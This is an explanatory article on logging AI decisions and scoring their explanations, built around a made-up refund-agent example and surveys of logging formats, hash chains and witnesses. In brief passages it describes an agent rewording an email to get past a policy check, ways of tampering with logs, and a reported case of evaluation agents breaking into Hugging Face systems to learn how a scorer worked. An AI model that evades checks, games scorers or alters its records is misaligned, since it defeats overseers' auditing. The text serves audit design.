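# Recording explanations with observations, actions and outcomes, and scoring them

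## What a decision record holds and what can be scored from it

A decision record is a log entry that links the information a system had when it decided, the action it took, a stated reason for the action, and what followed. The system may be a robot, a program that advises physicians, or a software agent that carries out tasks by calling other programs. Accident investigators use such records to reconstruct failures, and developers use them to find faults. The sensor readings and commands in a record are copies of events in the machine, while a reason in words is a claim about those events that can be wrong. How thoroughly anyone can check the reason depends on what else the record holds.

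### The four parts

The *observation* is everything the system had before it when it decided, including documents it retrieved and results that other programs (its tools) returned. The *action* is what the system did, including choosing to do nothing. The *explanation* is the recorded account of why the system took the action, whoever or whatever produced it. Each separable reason in the explanation is a *stated reason*. The *outcome* is what followed from the action, which often becomes known only later and sometimes never does.

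*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) studies a chat interface that lets operators ask about the behaviour of autonomous underwater vehicles. In one dialogue, the operator asks why a vehicle is spiralling up and is told that it is taking a GPS fix at the start of a survey to improve the quality of the data. In a record of this decision, the action is the climb, the observation would include the vehicle's depth and the time since its last fix, and the outcome is the quality of the survey data.

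Without the observation, nobody can check whether a fix was due, so a false reason can't be told from a true one. Without the action, nobody can check whether the vehicle's behaviour matched its reason, since it could have given the same explanation about GPS and dived. Commands and movements can also differ. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), a draft standard for robot recorders, provides separate fields for the position demanded of an actuator and its actual position. Without the outcome, nobody can test the explanation's forecast that a fix will improve the data. Without the explanation, engineers may still work out by experiment what the vehicle responded to, but they have no stated reason to score.

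The recorded observation has to be the one the deciding system had, which may be richer than what the explainer had. Underwater communication is limited and unreliable, so the interface in the study built its answers from whatever data had arrived and gave each a confidence level. At first it offered two possible reasons for the climb, both with medium confidence. Its reasons came from a decision tree based on an expert's commentary on mission videos. The answers may well have been right, but they came from outside the vehicle's control software, and only a record of what the vehicle sensed could help check them.

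### Drivers and justifications

Someone who asks "Why did it do that?" may want to know an action's driver or its justification. A *driver* is a part of the observation that, if changed, changes the action. A *justification* is a consideration that supports the action under the applicable rules or evidence, whether or not it drove the action. This distinction is central to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace the behaviour of agents built on large language models. *From Agent Traces to Trust* points out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without providing any support for it. Conversely, an agent can cite a passage that it never used.

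A person can check whether a document supports a decision by comparing the contents of the two, without access to the system. Checking whether the decision depended on the document requires finding out what the system would have done without it. This can seldom be determined from a log, because one step can come before another without influencing it. Testers usually do a *rerun*, in which they run the system again from the stored observation, either unchanged or with one thing edited. They can also deliberately add a factor that influences the decision, called a *planted cause*, and check whether the explanation mentions it.

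Wang and colleagues propose labeling every recorded link by its origin. A link is "instrumented" if the software that runs the agent emitted it, "inferred" if a person or a model judged afterwards that it exists, and "declared" if the agent reported it about itself. They rank declared links as the weakest. An agent's statement that it acted because of a certain document is a declared link, however precisely it cites the document.

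### From rule traces to written reasons

The expert systems of the 1970s were the first programs to explain themselves in this way. MYCIN advised physicians on which antimicrobial drugs to use by chaining if-then rules, and it could cite the rules behind a conclusion or behind a question it had just asked. It produced these explanations from a recorded trace of its reasoning (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*). Developers wanted programs to explain themselves largely so that people would accept them. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and lay users are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. Mueller and colleagues report a ranking of 15 desirable abilities for medical diagnostic systems in which explaining decisions to physicians came first and never making an incorrect diagnosis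 came fourteenth.

Since the same rules produced both the advice and the text explaining it, there was little chance that the text would misreport what drove the advice. But such a program did not contain the reasons behind its rules. One MYCIN rule held that if a patient has an infection and lives in the San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. A trace could show that the address had affected the conclusion, but not why an address should matter. Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, explained that programmers need this knowledge to write the code, but the code itself does not include it. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* likewise held that such rules can be justified only by deeper knowledge about disease. Swartout's own system, XPLAIN, was among the first to use background knowledge to justify its recommendations. Mueller and colleagues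 add that a justification can also be deceptive, as when a system's makers cite the prestige of the physicians they consulted. There was less research on explanation from the early 1990s to the early 2010s, a period they call the "explainability winter".

Robotics researchers approached the problem through accident investigation. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously log sensor data and internal status so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. Larger aircraft have carried such recorders since 1958, and modern ones log more than 1,000 parameters. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposed also storing the high-level decisions of the robot's AI. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) expected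 that a log of the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why it had decided wrongly. This is true for a robot whose reasoning, like MYCIN's, consists of steps a person can read. Winfield and colleagues are more cautious in the 2022 draft standard. They want decisions logged "ideally with the reasons", but they make the field for a decision and its reason optional. The fields for camera images and actuator positions are also optional, so a recorder could conform to the draft with entries that hold little more than a time and a checksum.

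Agents built on large language models can write out plans and rationales in ordinary language between actions, and whoever runs them can store this text at almost no cost. The text resembles MYCIN's trace, but Wang and colleagues treat it as something the model emitted, not as an observation of the computation that produced the action. This roughly reverses the situation of the 1970s, because investigators can now easily get an agent's justifications but not a record of what drove its actions. The same survey finds that published descriptions of existing tracing systems report no signing or other protection against later alteration of the log. Wang and colleagues chose and coded the survey's 71 works without an independent second coder, so the finding describes their sample and may not hold for every product in use.

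### What the scores measure

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, borrowed two terms from formal logic to describe explanations. *Soundness*, "nothing but the truth", is how truthful each part of an explanation is about the underlying system. *Completeness*, "the whole truth", is how much of that system the explanation describes. The researchers varied the two separately in explanations of a music recommender, which chose songs by pooling the votes of 100 decision trees. The soundest explanation showed a sample of the real trees. A less sound version showed one tree that imitated the pool's results, and the least sound showed a tree with a single feature, such as loudness. To vary completeness, the researchers disclosed 5, 10 or 15 of the similar listeners used to choose artists, and gave some participants an overview of the whole process.

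Seventeen people took part, spread over four combinations of soundness and completeness. Those who received explanations high in both took three of the top four scores for understanding the recommender, but with four or five people to a group, this is at most a hint. Participants also hardly distinguished soundness from completeness, which is a more useful result for designing a scoring scheme. Their ratings of the two differed by only 1.5 points on average on a 21-point scale. People given complete but unsound explanations even rated them slightly more sound than complete, so asking readers whether an explanation is complete does not measure its completeness.

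"All of the underlying system" was a workable standard for a recommender whose builders knew every part of it. Nobody can list every part of most systems, so completeness has to be measured against a declared list of what an explanation should mention, as the share of those items that it does mention. The list may contain the drivers identified through reruns or the considerations that a policy requires, and the same explanation can score well against one list and badly against the other.

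Papers can use the same term for different quantities. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues adopted both of Kulesza's terms but used completeness to mean the number of reasons and soundness to mean the level of detail, so a short, true reason counts as low in soundness. Their 21 participants, who all worked with software for underwater vehicles, reported the best understanding when given several terse reasons. They rated it 5.86 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.31 for several detailed reasons and 5.00 for a single detailed one. These ratings measured how much participants thought they had understood, whereas Kulesza and colleagues counted correct and incorrect statements about the system.

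*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that drove the action. It is close to soundness, but concerns only the truth about what caused the decision. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers had been confusing the two, and that the confusion is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, since the judge has no cue to doubt it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

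Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness. A person who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the system when it is right and perform better, even though those words played no part in its reasoning. By the same argument, a specialist's approval of a stated reason shows that the specialist accepts it as a justification, but gives no evidence that it influenced the decision.

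Because an explanation simplifies, some gap between it and the model's reasoning is inevitable, so they propose asking how faithful it is, and for which tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. A rerun is also a proxy, because it shows how the action responds to an edit but not the computation in between.

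*Trustworthiness* is the degree to which a reader can rely on an explanation without being misled. *Trust* is the reader's willingness to rely on it, which may not match its trustworthiness. Kulesza and colleagues measured trust by adding together each participant's ratings of soundness and completeness. The three lowest totals came from people given complete but unsound explanations, who were right to doubt the soundness but wrong to doubt the completeness.

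A faithful explanation can still be untrustworthy. Suppose the underwater vehicle surfaces because a faulty clock makes a GPS fix appear overdue. An explanation that cites the overdue fix is faithful, but it misleads an operator who believes the fix really is overdue. Later events might expose the error, but the stored observation would not, because it contains the same false reading.

Agreement with experts is a separate score that compares the explanation with specialists' interpretations of the same observation. Raters who all favour the same answer will often agree by chance, so analysts usually report *chance-corrected agreement*, which is the agreement beyond what those preferences alone would produce.

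| Score | Parts of the record it compares | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Explanation with observation and action | A declared reference list: reruns if it lists drivers, written rules or experts if it lists justifications |
| Faithfulness | Explanation with observation and action | Reruns from the stored observation, with parts of it edited |
| Trustworthiness | Explanation with observation, action and outcome | Reruns, and an independent check on facts that the observation may have wrong |
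| Agreement with experts | Explanation and action with the experts' view of the same observation | Several experts, and a correction for chance |
| Plausibility | Explanation with action | Readers, who rate how convincing it is |
| Trust | Explanation with action | Readers, who report or show how far they would rely on it |

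## Designing the record

An invented refund decision will serve as the example from here on. An online shop uses an agent built on a large language model to answer refund requests. A customer asks for a refund and attaches a photo of the item, and the agent refuses. The core of the record is short:

| Field | Refund record |
|---|---|
| Observation: the case | Item bought 34 days ago for 80 euros; photo showing a fault; three earlier refunds to the same customer |
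| Observation: the policy | 30-day window for refunds; faulty goods exempt from the window; orders above 200 euros go to a person; no rule about earlier refunds |
| Action | Refuse |
| Explanation | "The request came after the 30-day window." |
| Outcome | The shop reversed the refusal on appeal, 12 days later |

The explanation is accurate, since 34 days is more than 30. But it leaves out the exemption for faulty goods, and the photo shows a fault. Nobody can tell from these rows whether the three earlier refunds influenced the agent. Finding out requires rerunning the decision, which requires more fields in the record. The shop has to fill in most of them when the agent decides, because the information soon disappears.

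### What the agent saw and could have done

One decision usually takes several steps. The refund agent might look up the order, open the photo, fetch the policy and then refuse the refund, with a separate log entry for each step. Shared identifiers link these entries. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026), a logging framework for agents, gives every entry its own identifier, a precise time, a "trace" identifier shared by the whole episode, and a "span" identifier for the single operation. An investigator can then find the failed attempts that came before the final action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked a first version of the email and that a person approved the second. From this log, an auditor can't tell whether the email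 was routine or the agent reworded it to get past the check.

The *observation* field should hold exactly what reached the model, including the photo and the wording of the policy. If the software shrank the photo until the fault was invisible, only the shrunken version explains the refusal. Many designs store less. AlSayyad and colleagues log summaries of the arguments and results of an agent's operations. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a "decision artifact", a lasting record of how a system chose among its options. Its sample artifact lists the context only as references, such as "ctx-user-profile". A reference saves space, but the data it points to can change. Once the shop has paid the refund on appeal, the customer's profile will show four earlier refunds instead of three, so a rerun that follows the reference will start from a different observation.

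This field should also include missing information. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (Rezaee and Boccagno, 2026) presents an agent that reviews 30 days of a person's sleep and behaviour data and adjusts reminders on that person's phone. Each log entry lists the data reviewed, the data missing, the decision, the reason, any changes and any errors. The agent ran eight times in one week on the first author's own data and made only one change, adding a reminder to take an afternoon walk. The other seven runs also produced entries, so the researchers could tell a decision to change nothing from a failed run. In the refund case, the equivalent is to log "no photo received" and "photo received but not opened" as different facts.

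The next item in the record is the *options considered*. Chernov's artifact lists every candidate and, for each rejected one, the rule that eliminated it. The refund agent could presumably approve, refuse or pass the case to a person. If the shop's software blocked approval after day 30, the refusal came from the software, and the model's reading of the photo made no difference. Developers should therefore take the list from the program that limits the agent's actions. A model that lists its options afterwards may include some it never considered.

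The *action* field needs the full command and the response to it. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct what happened. A language model can also act differently on identical input, so the record should include the *probability* of the chosen action wherever the software can supply it. Analysts need this probability to estimate from old records how a different way of choosing actions would have performed, and they may be unable to obtain it once the provider has withdrawn the model.

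### The explanation and the later entries

The record should include the *explanation*'s exact wording, who or what wrote it, and when. The agent may have written the sentence about the 30-day window before it refused, or another program may have written it when the customer complained, in which case it can't have influenced the refusal.

The record should include the versions of the model, the prompt and the policy. The sleep agent follows a plain-text file of instructions that its user can edit at any time, so a reader needs the instructions in force that day to judge an old entry. Chernov's sample artifact names each policy with its version number. If the shop later lengthened its refund window, a reader who checked the old explanation against the new policy would wrongly call it false. The versions also matter for reruns, because a rerun on a newer model is evidence about that model rather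 than the original.

A field for *human intervention* records who approved, changed or overrode the decision, and when. The order was below 200 euros, so the policy didn't send it to anyone for review. The entry should be an explicit "none", because a blank could also mean that the logger missed an approval. If an employee had rewritten the explanation before it went to the customer, the field would need to show that, so that nobody scores the employee's explanation as the agent's.

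The *outcome* goes in a later entry that carries the identifier of the original decision. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for recording reasoning in which nobody may edit a stored record, corrections must be added as linked revisions, and any program that acts on a record must add what it did. Keeping the original intact lets readers distinguish the information the agent had from what came to light 12 days later. The entry for the appeal should also give the reason for the reversal. The shop may have accepted that the item was faulty, or it may only have wanted to keep a customer, and the first reason counts much more heavily against the explanation.

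### How existing formats compare

AgentTrace sorts entries into three "surfaces". The operational surface covers the agent's operations, with their start, completion, duration and errors. The cognitive surface covers exchanges with the language model, including prompts, replies and any reasoning text or confidence estimates. The contextual surface covers traffic with outside systems such as databases, websites and files. In the refund case, fetching the photo would be contextual, the command that issues the refusal would be operational, and the agent's remarks about the 30-day window would be cognitive. The framework finds reasoning text by looking for tags or fixed fields in the model's output, so it can't extract reasoning that appears anywhere else. AlSayyad and colleagues describe no field for rejected options or later outcomes. They say the framework adds little overhead but report no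 measurements.

Unlike AgentTrace, which records events, TRACE records arguments. Each record contains a claim, its type, the evidence, the "warrants" that connect the evidence to the claim, the "defeaters" that would overturn the claim, a verdict, and a list of what is missing. In the refund example, the claim might be that the customer has no right to a refund, the evidence would be the purchase date, and the warrant would be the 30-day rule. The fault would go under defeaters, and anyone filling in that field properly would have had to address the photo.

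A language model may well fill in these fields, although Chang and Chang argue that language models produce associations and not reasoning. They acknowledge the apparent circularity, but reply that a typed field gives other programs something definite to check, and that developers must measure how reliably models fill it. They leave that evaluation to future work, and their one operational example, a flood rescue, is only an illustration. A link between claim and evidence that the deciding agent enters about itself is still only declared, in the terms of the earlier survey by Wang and colleagues. TRACE could therefore make it much easier to see which justifications an explanation omits, but it adds little evidence about what drove the action.

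The two designs also differ in what happens when logging fails. AlSayyad and colleagues never let a logging fault stop the agent, so the shop keeps answering customers during a fault, but some refusals may leave no usable entry. Chang and Chang forbid any lasting change, such as a cleared plan or a stored memory, unless a record with a verdict exists, so refusals wait until the logger works again. The right choice depends on how much harm a delay would do, since a refund can wait an hour but a robot that has to brake must do so immediately.

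Two older standards underlie much of this work. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes how things came about using entities (a photo, a policy text), activities (the decision) and agents (the model, the shop). Its relations include use, generation, derivation, revision and invalidation. Wang and colleagues found that PROV has no equivalent of "supports" or "contradicts", because it records how things were produced and does not compare their contents. A PROV record can therefore show that the refund decision used the photo, but not that the photo counts against the refusal. AgentTrace takes its traces and spans from the second standard, OpenTelemetry, which engineers use to follow a request through many connected programs.

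Wang and colleagues conclude that the lack of a unified format is a central open problem. Few of the formats they reviewed jointly represent reasoning steps, retrieved documents, tool calls, memory, messages between agents, intermediate claims and changes to the outside world. None of the 25 benchmarks in their catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence to consequences. They say that filling this gap requires records that people have labelled with the true relations between entries, and runs that others can replay, rather than more test tasks of the current kind. Much of the work on logging tools in their sample had not passed peer review, so they advise readers to give their conclusions about that area less weight.

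### Whether a richer record answers more questions

Chernov tested whether an auditor can learn more from a decision artifact than from an ordinary log. He took his cases from a public library of policies for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. Programs called admission controllers apply these policies by accepting or rejecting one proposed change at a time. For ten of the policies, the library has a compliant and a non-compliant example, and Chernov's prototype had to choose between the two. He then asked which of six questions an auditor could answer from each record alone.

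| Auditor's question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it choose? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant option available? | Yes | No |
| Can the auditor re-derive the decision? | Yes | No |

The score of six to two follows largely from the set-up. Chernov wrote the questions himself, and an admission controller that receives only one proposal has no alternatives to log. The most demanding item was re-deriving the decision, which worked for all ten decisions. The auditor picked the highest-ranked candidate that had passed the policy check and compared it with the recorded choice. This confirms that the record is internally consistent, but if the policy check had wrongly passed a candidate, the auditor would repeat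 the error.

The prototype also received a full score even though its record was incomplete. Chernov specifies seven items for an artifact. The prototype stored three in full (the candidates, the rejected alternatives and the rationale) and three in part, and it didn't store a snapshot of the context. None of the six questions required that snapshot, but a rerun would require it.

### Measuring the record itself

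Nian and colleagues offer formulas for the quality of a record. They start from the *policy-relevant* actions, such as tool calls, database queries, file operations and approvals:

- **Action coverage** is the number of policy-relevant actions that left any trace in the record, divided by the number that took place.
- **Record fidelity** is the share of the fields needed to reconstruct an action that the record contains, averaged over the actions that left a trace.

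Suppose the refund agent took four such actions: it looked up the order, opened the photo, read the refund history and issued the refusal. If the logger misses the opening of the photo, action coverage is 3/4, or 0.75. Suppose reconstructing an action takes four fields: the command, its arguments, the result and the time. If the logger stored all four for the order lookup and the refund history, but only the command and the time for the refusal, record fidelity is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.83. Both figures are necessary because a log can mention every action and still contain too little to reconstruct any of them.

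Developers testing a log need to count the actions that took place from a separate source, because otherwise a logger that misses half of them will appear to have recorded them all. They can count the actions in a trial run where they control every tool, or get the count from systems that keep their own records, such as the shop's payment provider.

The formulas also cover whole phases of an episode, such as retries, approvals and handovers between agents. Nian and colleagues measure the share of phases that the record shows and, separately, the amount of activity in the missing ones. If a record shows 90 percent of phases, the rest might contain one step or a thousand. A reader also can't tell from the share alone whether a phase never happened or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest that loggers may need to mark the start and end of each phase explicitly.

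Another measure, from Nian and colleagues, is the share of program-checkable rules that the record can decide. The record may show that the agent complied with a rule or broke it, or the rule may be *undecidable* because a necessary field is missing. The refund policy has two relevant rules: late requests fail unless the goods are faulty, and orders above 200 euros go to a person. The price is enough to decide the second. A program that only compares fields cannot decide the first, because the record holds a photo but no field stating whether the item is faulty. The record therefore decides one rule of two. A field for the agent's finding about the fault would make the first rule decidable too, and would show whether the agent had made any finding. Nian and colleagues prove that if a required field is missing from every relevant entry, no number of other entries can make the rule decidable.

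The language developers use to write rules also limits which policies they can express. Chernov's first version let a rule compare one field with one value, and it could express only 3 of the 49 policies in the Kubernetes library. Most real policies apply to every member of a group, such as a requirement that all the programs in a package come from approved sources. Adding rules of this kind let him express 28 of the policies. A shop with a rule about every item in an order would likewise have to log each item separately.

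The right level for these figures is unsettled. Nian and colleagues define a system as auditable when each measure reaches a threshold that suits the deployment, but they don't say how to set the thresholds.

Nian and colleagues measured the delay added by their firewall program, Aegis, which intercepts each tool call, checks it against the policies and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 percent of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. This hardly matters, because a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. But they were testing their own tool, and they acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen the case. The figures also cover only the interception of tool calls, not the storage of all the information the model had. False alarms are a further drawback, because Aegis blocks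 calls as well as recording them. It raised a false alarm on 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls.

### Protecting the record from changes

After losing the appeal, the shop might want to change the record, for instance by adding the fault to the explanation. Nian and colleagues rank protection against such changes on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can edit entries unnoticed. At level 1, the log accepts only additions, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but the entries aren't cryptographically linked. Level 2 links them in a hash chain. At level 3, a digital signature also lets outsiders verify the entries without relying on the system that wrote them.

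A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from content, and any change to the content produces a different one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone rewrites the refund explanation, the hash of that entry no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will notice. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that builds such chains for agents and lets anyone run the check without a key or an account.

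A shop that holds the whole file can defeat the check by deleting the refusal and recomputing every later hash. The usual remedy is a *witness*, an outside party that periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. If the shop then removes an old entry, its file will no longer match the witness's record.

Neither the chain nor the witness can reveal an entry that nobody wrote. If the refusal never reached the logger, the entries on either side still link correctly, and the witness receives a count that is already too low. To find the gap, someone has to compare the log with an independent trace of the same event, such as the refusal email on a mail server. Chang and Chang propose blocking every action that has no record, which prevents such gaps as long as the agent cannot bypass the block.

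Nian and colleagues note that a signature added today can't show that the record was intact yesterday. Wang and colleagues point out that a protected record can still contain a wrong judgement about which evidence supported which claim. For example, a hash chain will preserve the refund agent's explanation whether or not it is faithful.

### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face logs

An incident in July 2026 shows how much investigators' findings can depend on which logs survive. Agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates such models, investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand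 how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

A list of commands would be weak evidence for a conclusion like that, since either aim could lead an agent to the same machines and files. Agents' messages to one another can help distinguish the two aims. But the messages contain only the reasons the agents stated, so METR was right to use the cautious word "seemed". Confirming the motive would require rerunning the task with agents that already knew how the scorer worked, to see whether they still attacked.

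Hugging Face had a harder task. Kuan told Help Net Security that the intrusion involved roughly 17,600 actions over five days. He said the company reported that reconstructing them by hand was impractical and that it could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. Kuan plans to fund his work by selling a witness service, so he has an interest in the example. Even so, investigators can't tell whether an agent was idle or active during periods without logs, let alone why.

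Investigators can sometimes recover part of what a record is missing, but only if it left a trace somewhere. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a faint statistical signal in each agent's writing, so that an auditor can work out which agent wrote which passage of a shared text. With four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 percent of the text correctly. When the researchers stripped out everything that identified the agents, that figure fell to between 21 and 24 percent. The operator has to install the signal beforehand, and the method recovers authorship, not the observation or the reason.

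### Privacy, retention and the law

The full observation is the most useful field for reruns and also the most sensitive. The refund record contains a customer's purchase, refund history and a photo that may show the inside of a home. Kuan's package never stores the raw values that an agent passes to its tools. It stores their hashes and a summary, after removing anything that matches common formats for passwords and personal data from the summary. This gives customers some protection, but matching text formats won't detect a face in a photo. It also rules out reruns, because nobody can recover the photo from its hash. A hash alone also protects short values poorly, because anyone can hash the numbers from 0 to 10 and see which one matches the customer's count of earlier refunds.

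Wang and colleagues observe that privacy conflicts with protection against tampering, because redaction can remove material a verifier would check. They suggest that it may be enough to protect the structure of a record, meaning its entries, links and order, without disclosing the contents. The shop could do this by keeping observations in a separate encrypted store with few authorised readers and putting only their hashes, computed with a random secret, in the chain. It could then delete an old photo without breaking the chain. Nian and colleagues list similar techniques as plausible but say they have not established which ones preserve enough detail for an audit.

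The shop has to keep its records for longer than its appeals take. If it had deleted the photo after a week, nobody could have rerun the decision when the outcome arrived on day 12. The storage needed depends mostly on how often records repeat the same material. The shop can store each version of its policy once and refer to it by its hash, which, unlike a reference to a live profile, can't end up pointing to different content without anyone noticing. The sleep agent could save a lot of storage by avoiding repetition, because it reviews the last 30 days every day, so consecutive observations share 29 of them. Its log entries note only the dates and the amount of data, so a decision can be rerun only if the underlying database still holds the readings.

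Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so a refund agent would probably fall outside it. The shop might still face private demands for logs. Kuan says that the AIUC-1 standard now requires logs that reveal tampering, and that insurers have begun to ask about them. Article 12 concerns events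 and does not mention reasons, so a log without explanations could satisfy it.

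## Obtaining the explanation

The refund record gives one reason for the refusal: "The request came after the 30-day window." That sentence could have come from at least five sources, and it would be evidence of something different in each case.

| Source | What the sentence is evidence of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning before it acts | Text that was in the model's input when it chose, and so could have influenced the choice | The choice may not have depended on it |
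| The model's account after it acts | What the model writes when asked to explain a refusal | It can't have influenced the refusal |
| An account derived from the program's own goals and plans | The rule or plan that the software followed | It covers only what the program represents explicitly |
| A second model's account, written from the log | What an outside reader can infer from the recorded events | The writer may have had more or less information than the agent |
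| A human operator's reason | What the person could and would report | Memory fails, and the request itself can change the decision |

Each piece of text a language model produces depends on the text before it, so reasoning written before an action can influence that action. "Rerunning decisions to find what drove them" describes tests for whether it did.

The order of the answer and the reason matters even within one reply. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had language models sort security alerts and required the answer on the first line and a one-sentence reason on the second. A log that gives the whole reply a single timestamp would not show that the reason came after the answer. A developer who wants a reason that could have affected the decision has to ask for it before the answer.

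A model that explains a refusal afterwards has the refusal in its input and only needs to find a rule that fits. That rule may be a good justification. If the shop asks a week later and the provider has since replaced the model, the answer comes from its replacement, even if it begins with "I refused because".

### Deriving the reason from the program

Software that decides by explicit rules can give a better-grounded explanation, as MYCIN did. *Belief-desire-intention* agents are a more recent example. Their "beliefs" are stored statements about the world, their "desires" are goals, and their "intentions" are the plans they have started to carry out. Each plan has a trigger (such as a new goal), a context condition that must hold before the agent can select the plan, and a body of steps.

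Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpeaX*, derive explanations from what such an agent did during a particular run. Their method needs a trace that records, for each moment, the agent's beliefs, the plans available to it with their details filled in, and the step it executed. Given the question "Why did you do X at time t?", the explainer works as follows:

1. It checks that the trace contains X at time t. If not, it returns no reasons.
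2. It finds the plan that contained X and reports the goal the plan served. If that plan was itself a step towards a larger goal, it reports the larger goal too.
3. It reports the context condition of each of these plans, with the time at which the condition held.
4. It reports any precondition of X itself, leaving out whatever earlier steps had already brought about.
5. It looks for other plans with the same trigger. If one was unavailable because its context condition failed, it reports the failure. If one was available but the agent preferred another, it reports the preference.

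Winikoff and colleagues try this on a cleaning robot that scans a row of locations for garbage. In one plan, which applies when there is no garbage at the robot's location, the robot moves on and checks again. In another, which applies when there is garbage, it works through several subgoals to pick up the garbage and carry it to a disposal point. At time 1 the robot moved to the next location, and at time 2 it picked up garbage.

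When asked why the robot picked up garbage at time 2, the explainer lists the beliefs that garbage was present at time 2 and that none was present at time 1, along with five goals, from checking the locations down to taking the garbage. It also reports that the plan for moving on was unavailable at time 2 because its condition had failed. The times are important because the robot repeats the same actions, and an explanation drawn from the plan's text alone could not distinguish one pickup from another.

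A user can also ask why the robot did X rather than some alternative. The explainer then drops every reason that supports the alternative equally well. This makes the answer much shorter when most of the reasons are goals that both actions would serve.

Winikoff and colleagues say that gaps in the trace can make an explanation less detailed, and that some of their assumptions can add extra factors, but never incorrect ones. This claim covers only what the program recorded and checked, so if a sensor mistook a shadow for garbage, the explanation would still cite garbage. An extra factor also might not have driven the action. The evidence so far is a demonstration in which the researchers translated the robot's trace into the explainer's format by hand. The method also ignores internal actions whose effects nobody has modelled, and it can trace only simple inferences from one belief to another.

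A program-derived account can't explain the refund agent's own choice, because a language model has no list of plans with conditions to inspect. Winikoff and colleagues make a similar point about agents that use language models to generate plans, which lack a stable symbolic structure. But the account could explain the software around the model. If that software blocks every approval after day 30, the account can show that the block applied, without anyone asking the model.

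### Mining reasons from logs

Many agents keep logs but have no component for explaining themselves. *Mining and Validating Belief-Based Agent Explanations* (Alelaimat, Ghose and Dam, 2023) describes a way to get explanations from the logs instead. The method merges a log of the agent's actions with a log of the beliefs it acquired, in order of time, then searches for beliefs that regularly appear just before a given action.

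Their example is a simulated pilot whose engine fails during take-off, when the plane is moving too fast to stop safely and too slowly to climb safely. The pilot agent has one plan for stopping and one for continuing, and both have the same trigger and condition. An explanation built from those conditions would therefore give the same reason for opposite actions. The choice depends on something the program's text doesn't represent.

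The logs cover two flights. The agent stopped on the one with a dry runway and a crosswind, and continued on the one with a wet runway and a headwind. The mined explanations include these conditions, so they distinguish the two decisions. But with only two flights, any other difference between them would fit the decisions just as well, and the wind may not have affected either decision.

More data helps with coincidences of this sort. Alelaimat and colleagues accepted a pattern only if it met thresholds for *support* (how often the pattern appears in the log) and *confidence* (how reliably the action follows the beliefs). They tested the method on 1,000 synthetic runs of a firefighting agent and measured *precision* (the share of mined explanations that were correct) and *recall* (the share of actual explanations that were found). When they required a confidence of 100 percent, precision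 was 0.89 and recall was 0.57. At 80 percent, precision fell to 0.82 and recall rose to 0.85. The support threshold had a larger effect. At its strictest setting, precision was 0.92 but recall was only 0.23.

The method assumes that the beliefs enabling an action appear shortly before it, and Alelaimat and colleagues acknowledge that this can mislead. Suppose the refund agent loads the policy once each morning but looks up a customer's earlier refunds before every decision. The 30-day rule would seldom appear just before a refusal, so the miner would tend to miss it. The refund history would appear every time, so the miner might report it as a reason even if it never affected a decision. It is therefore best to treat mined explanations as hypotheses and test them by rerunning the decision.

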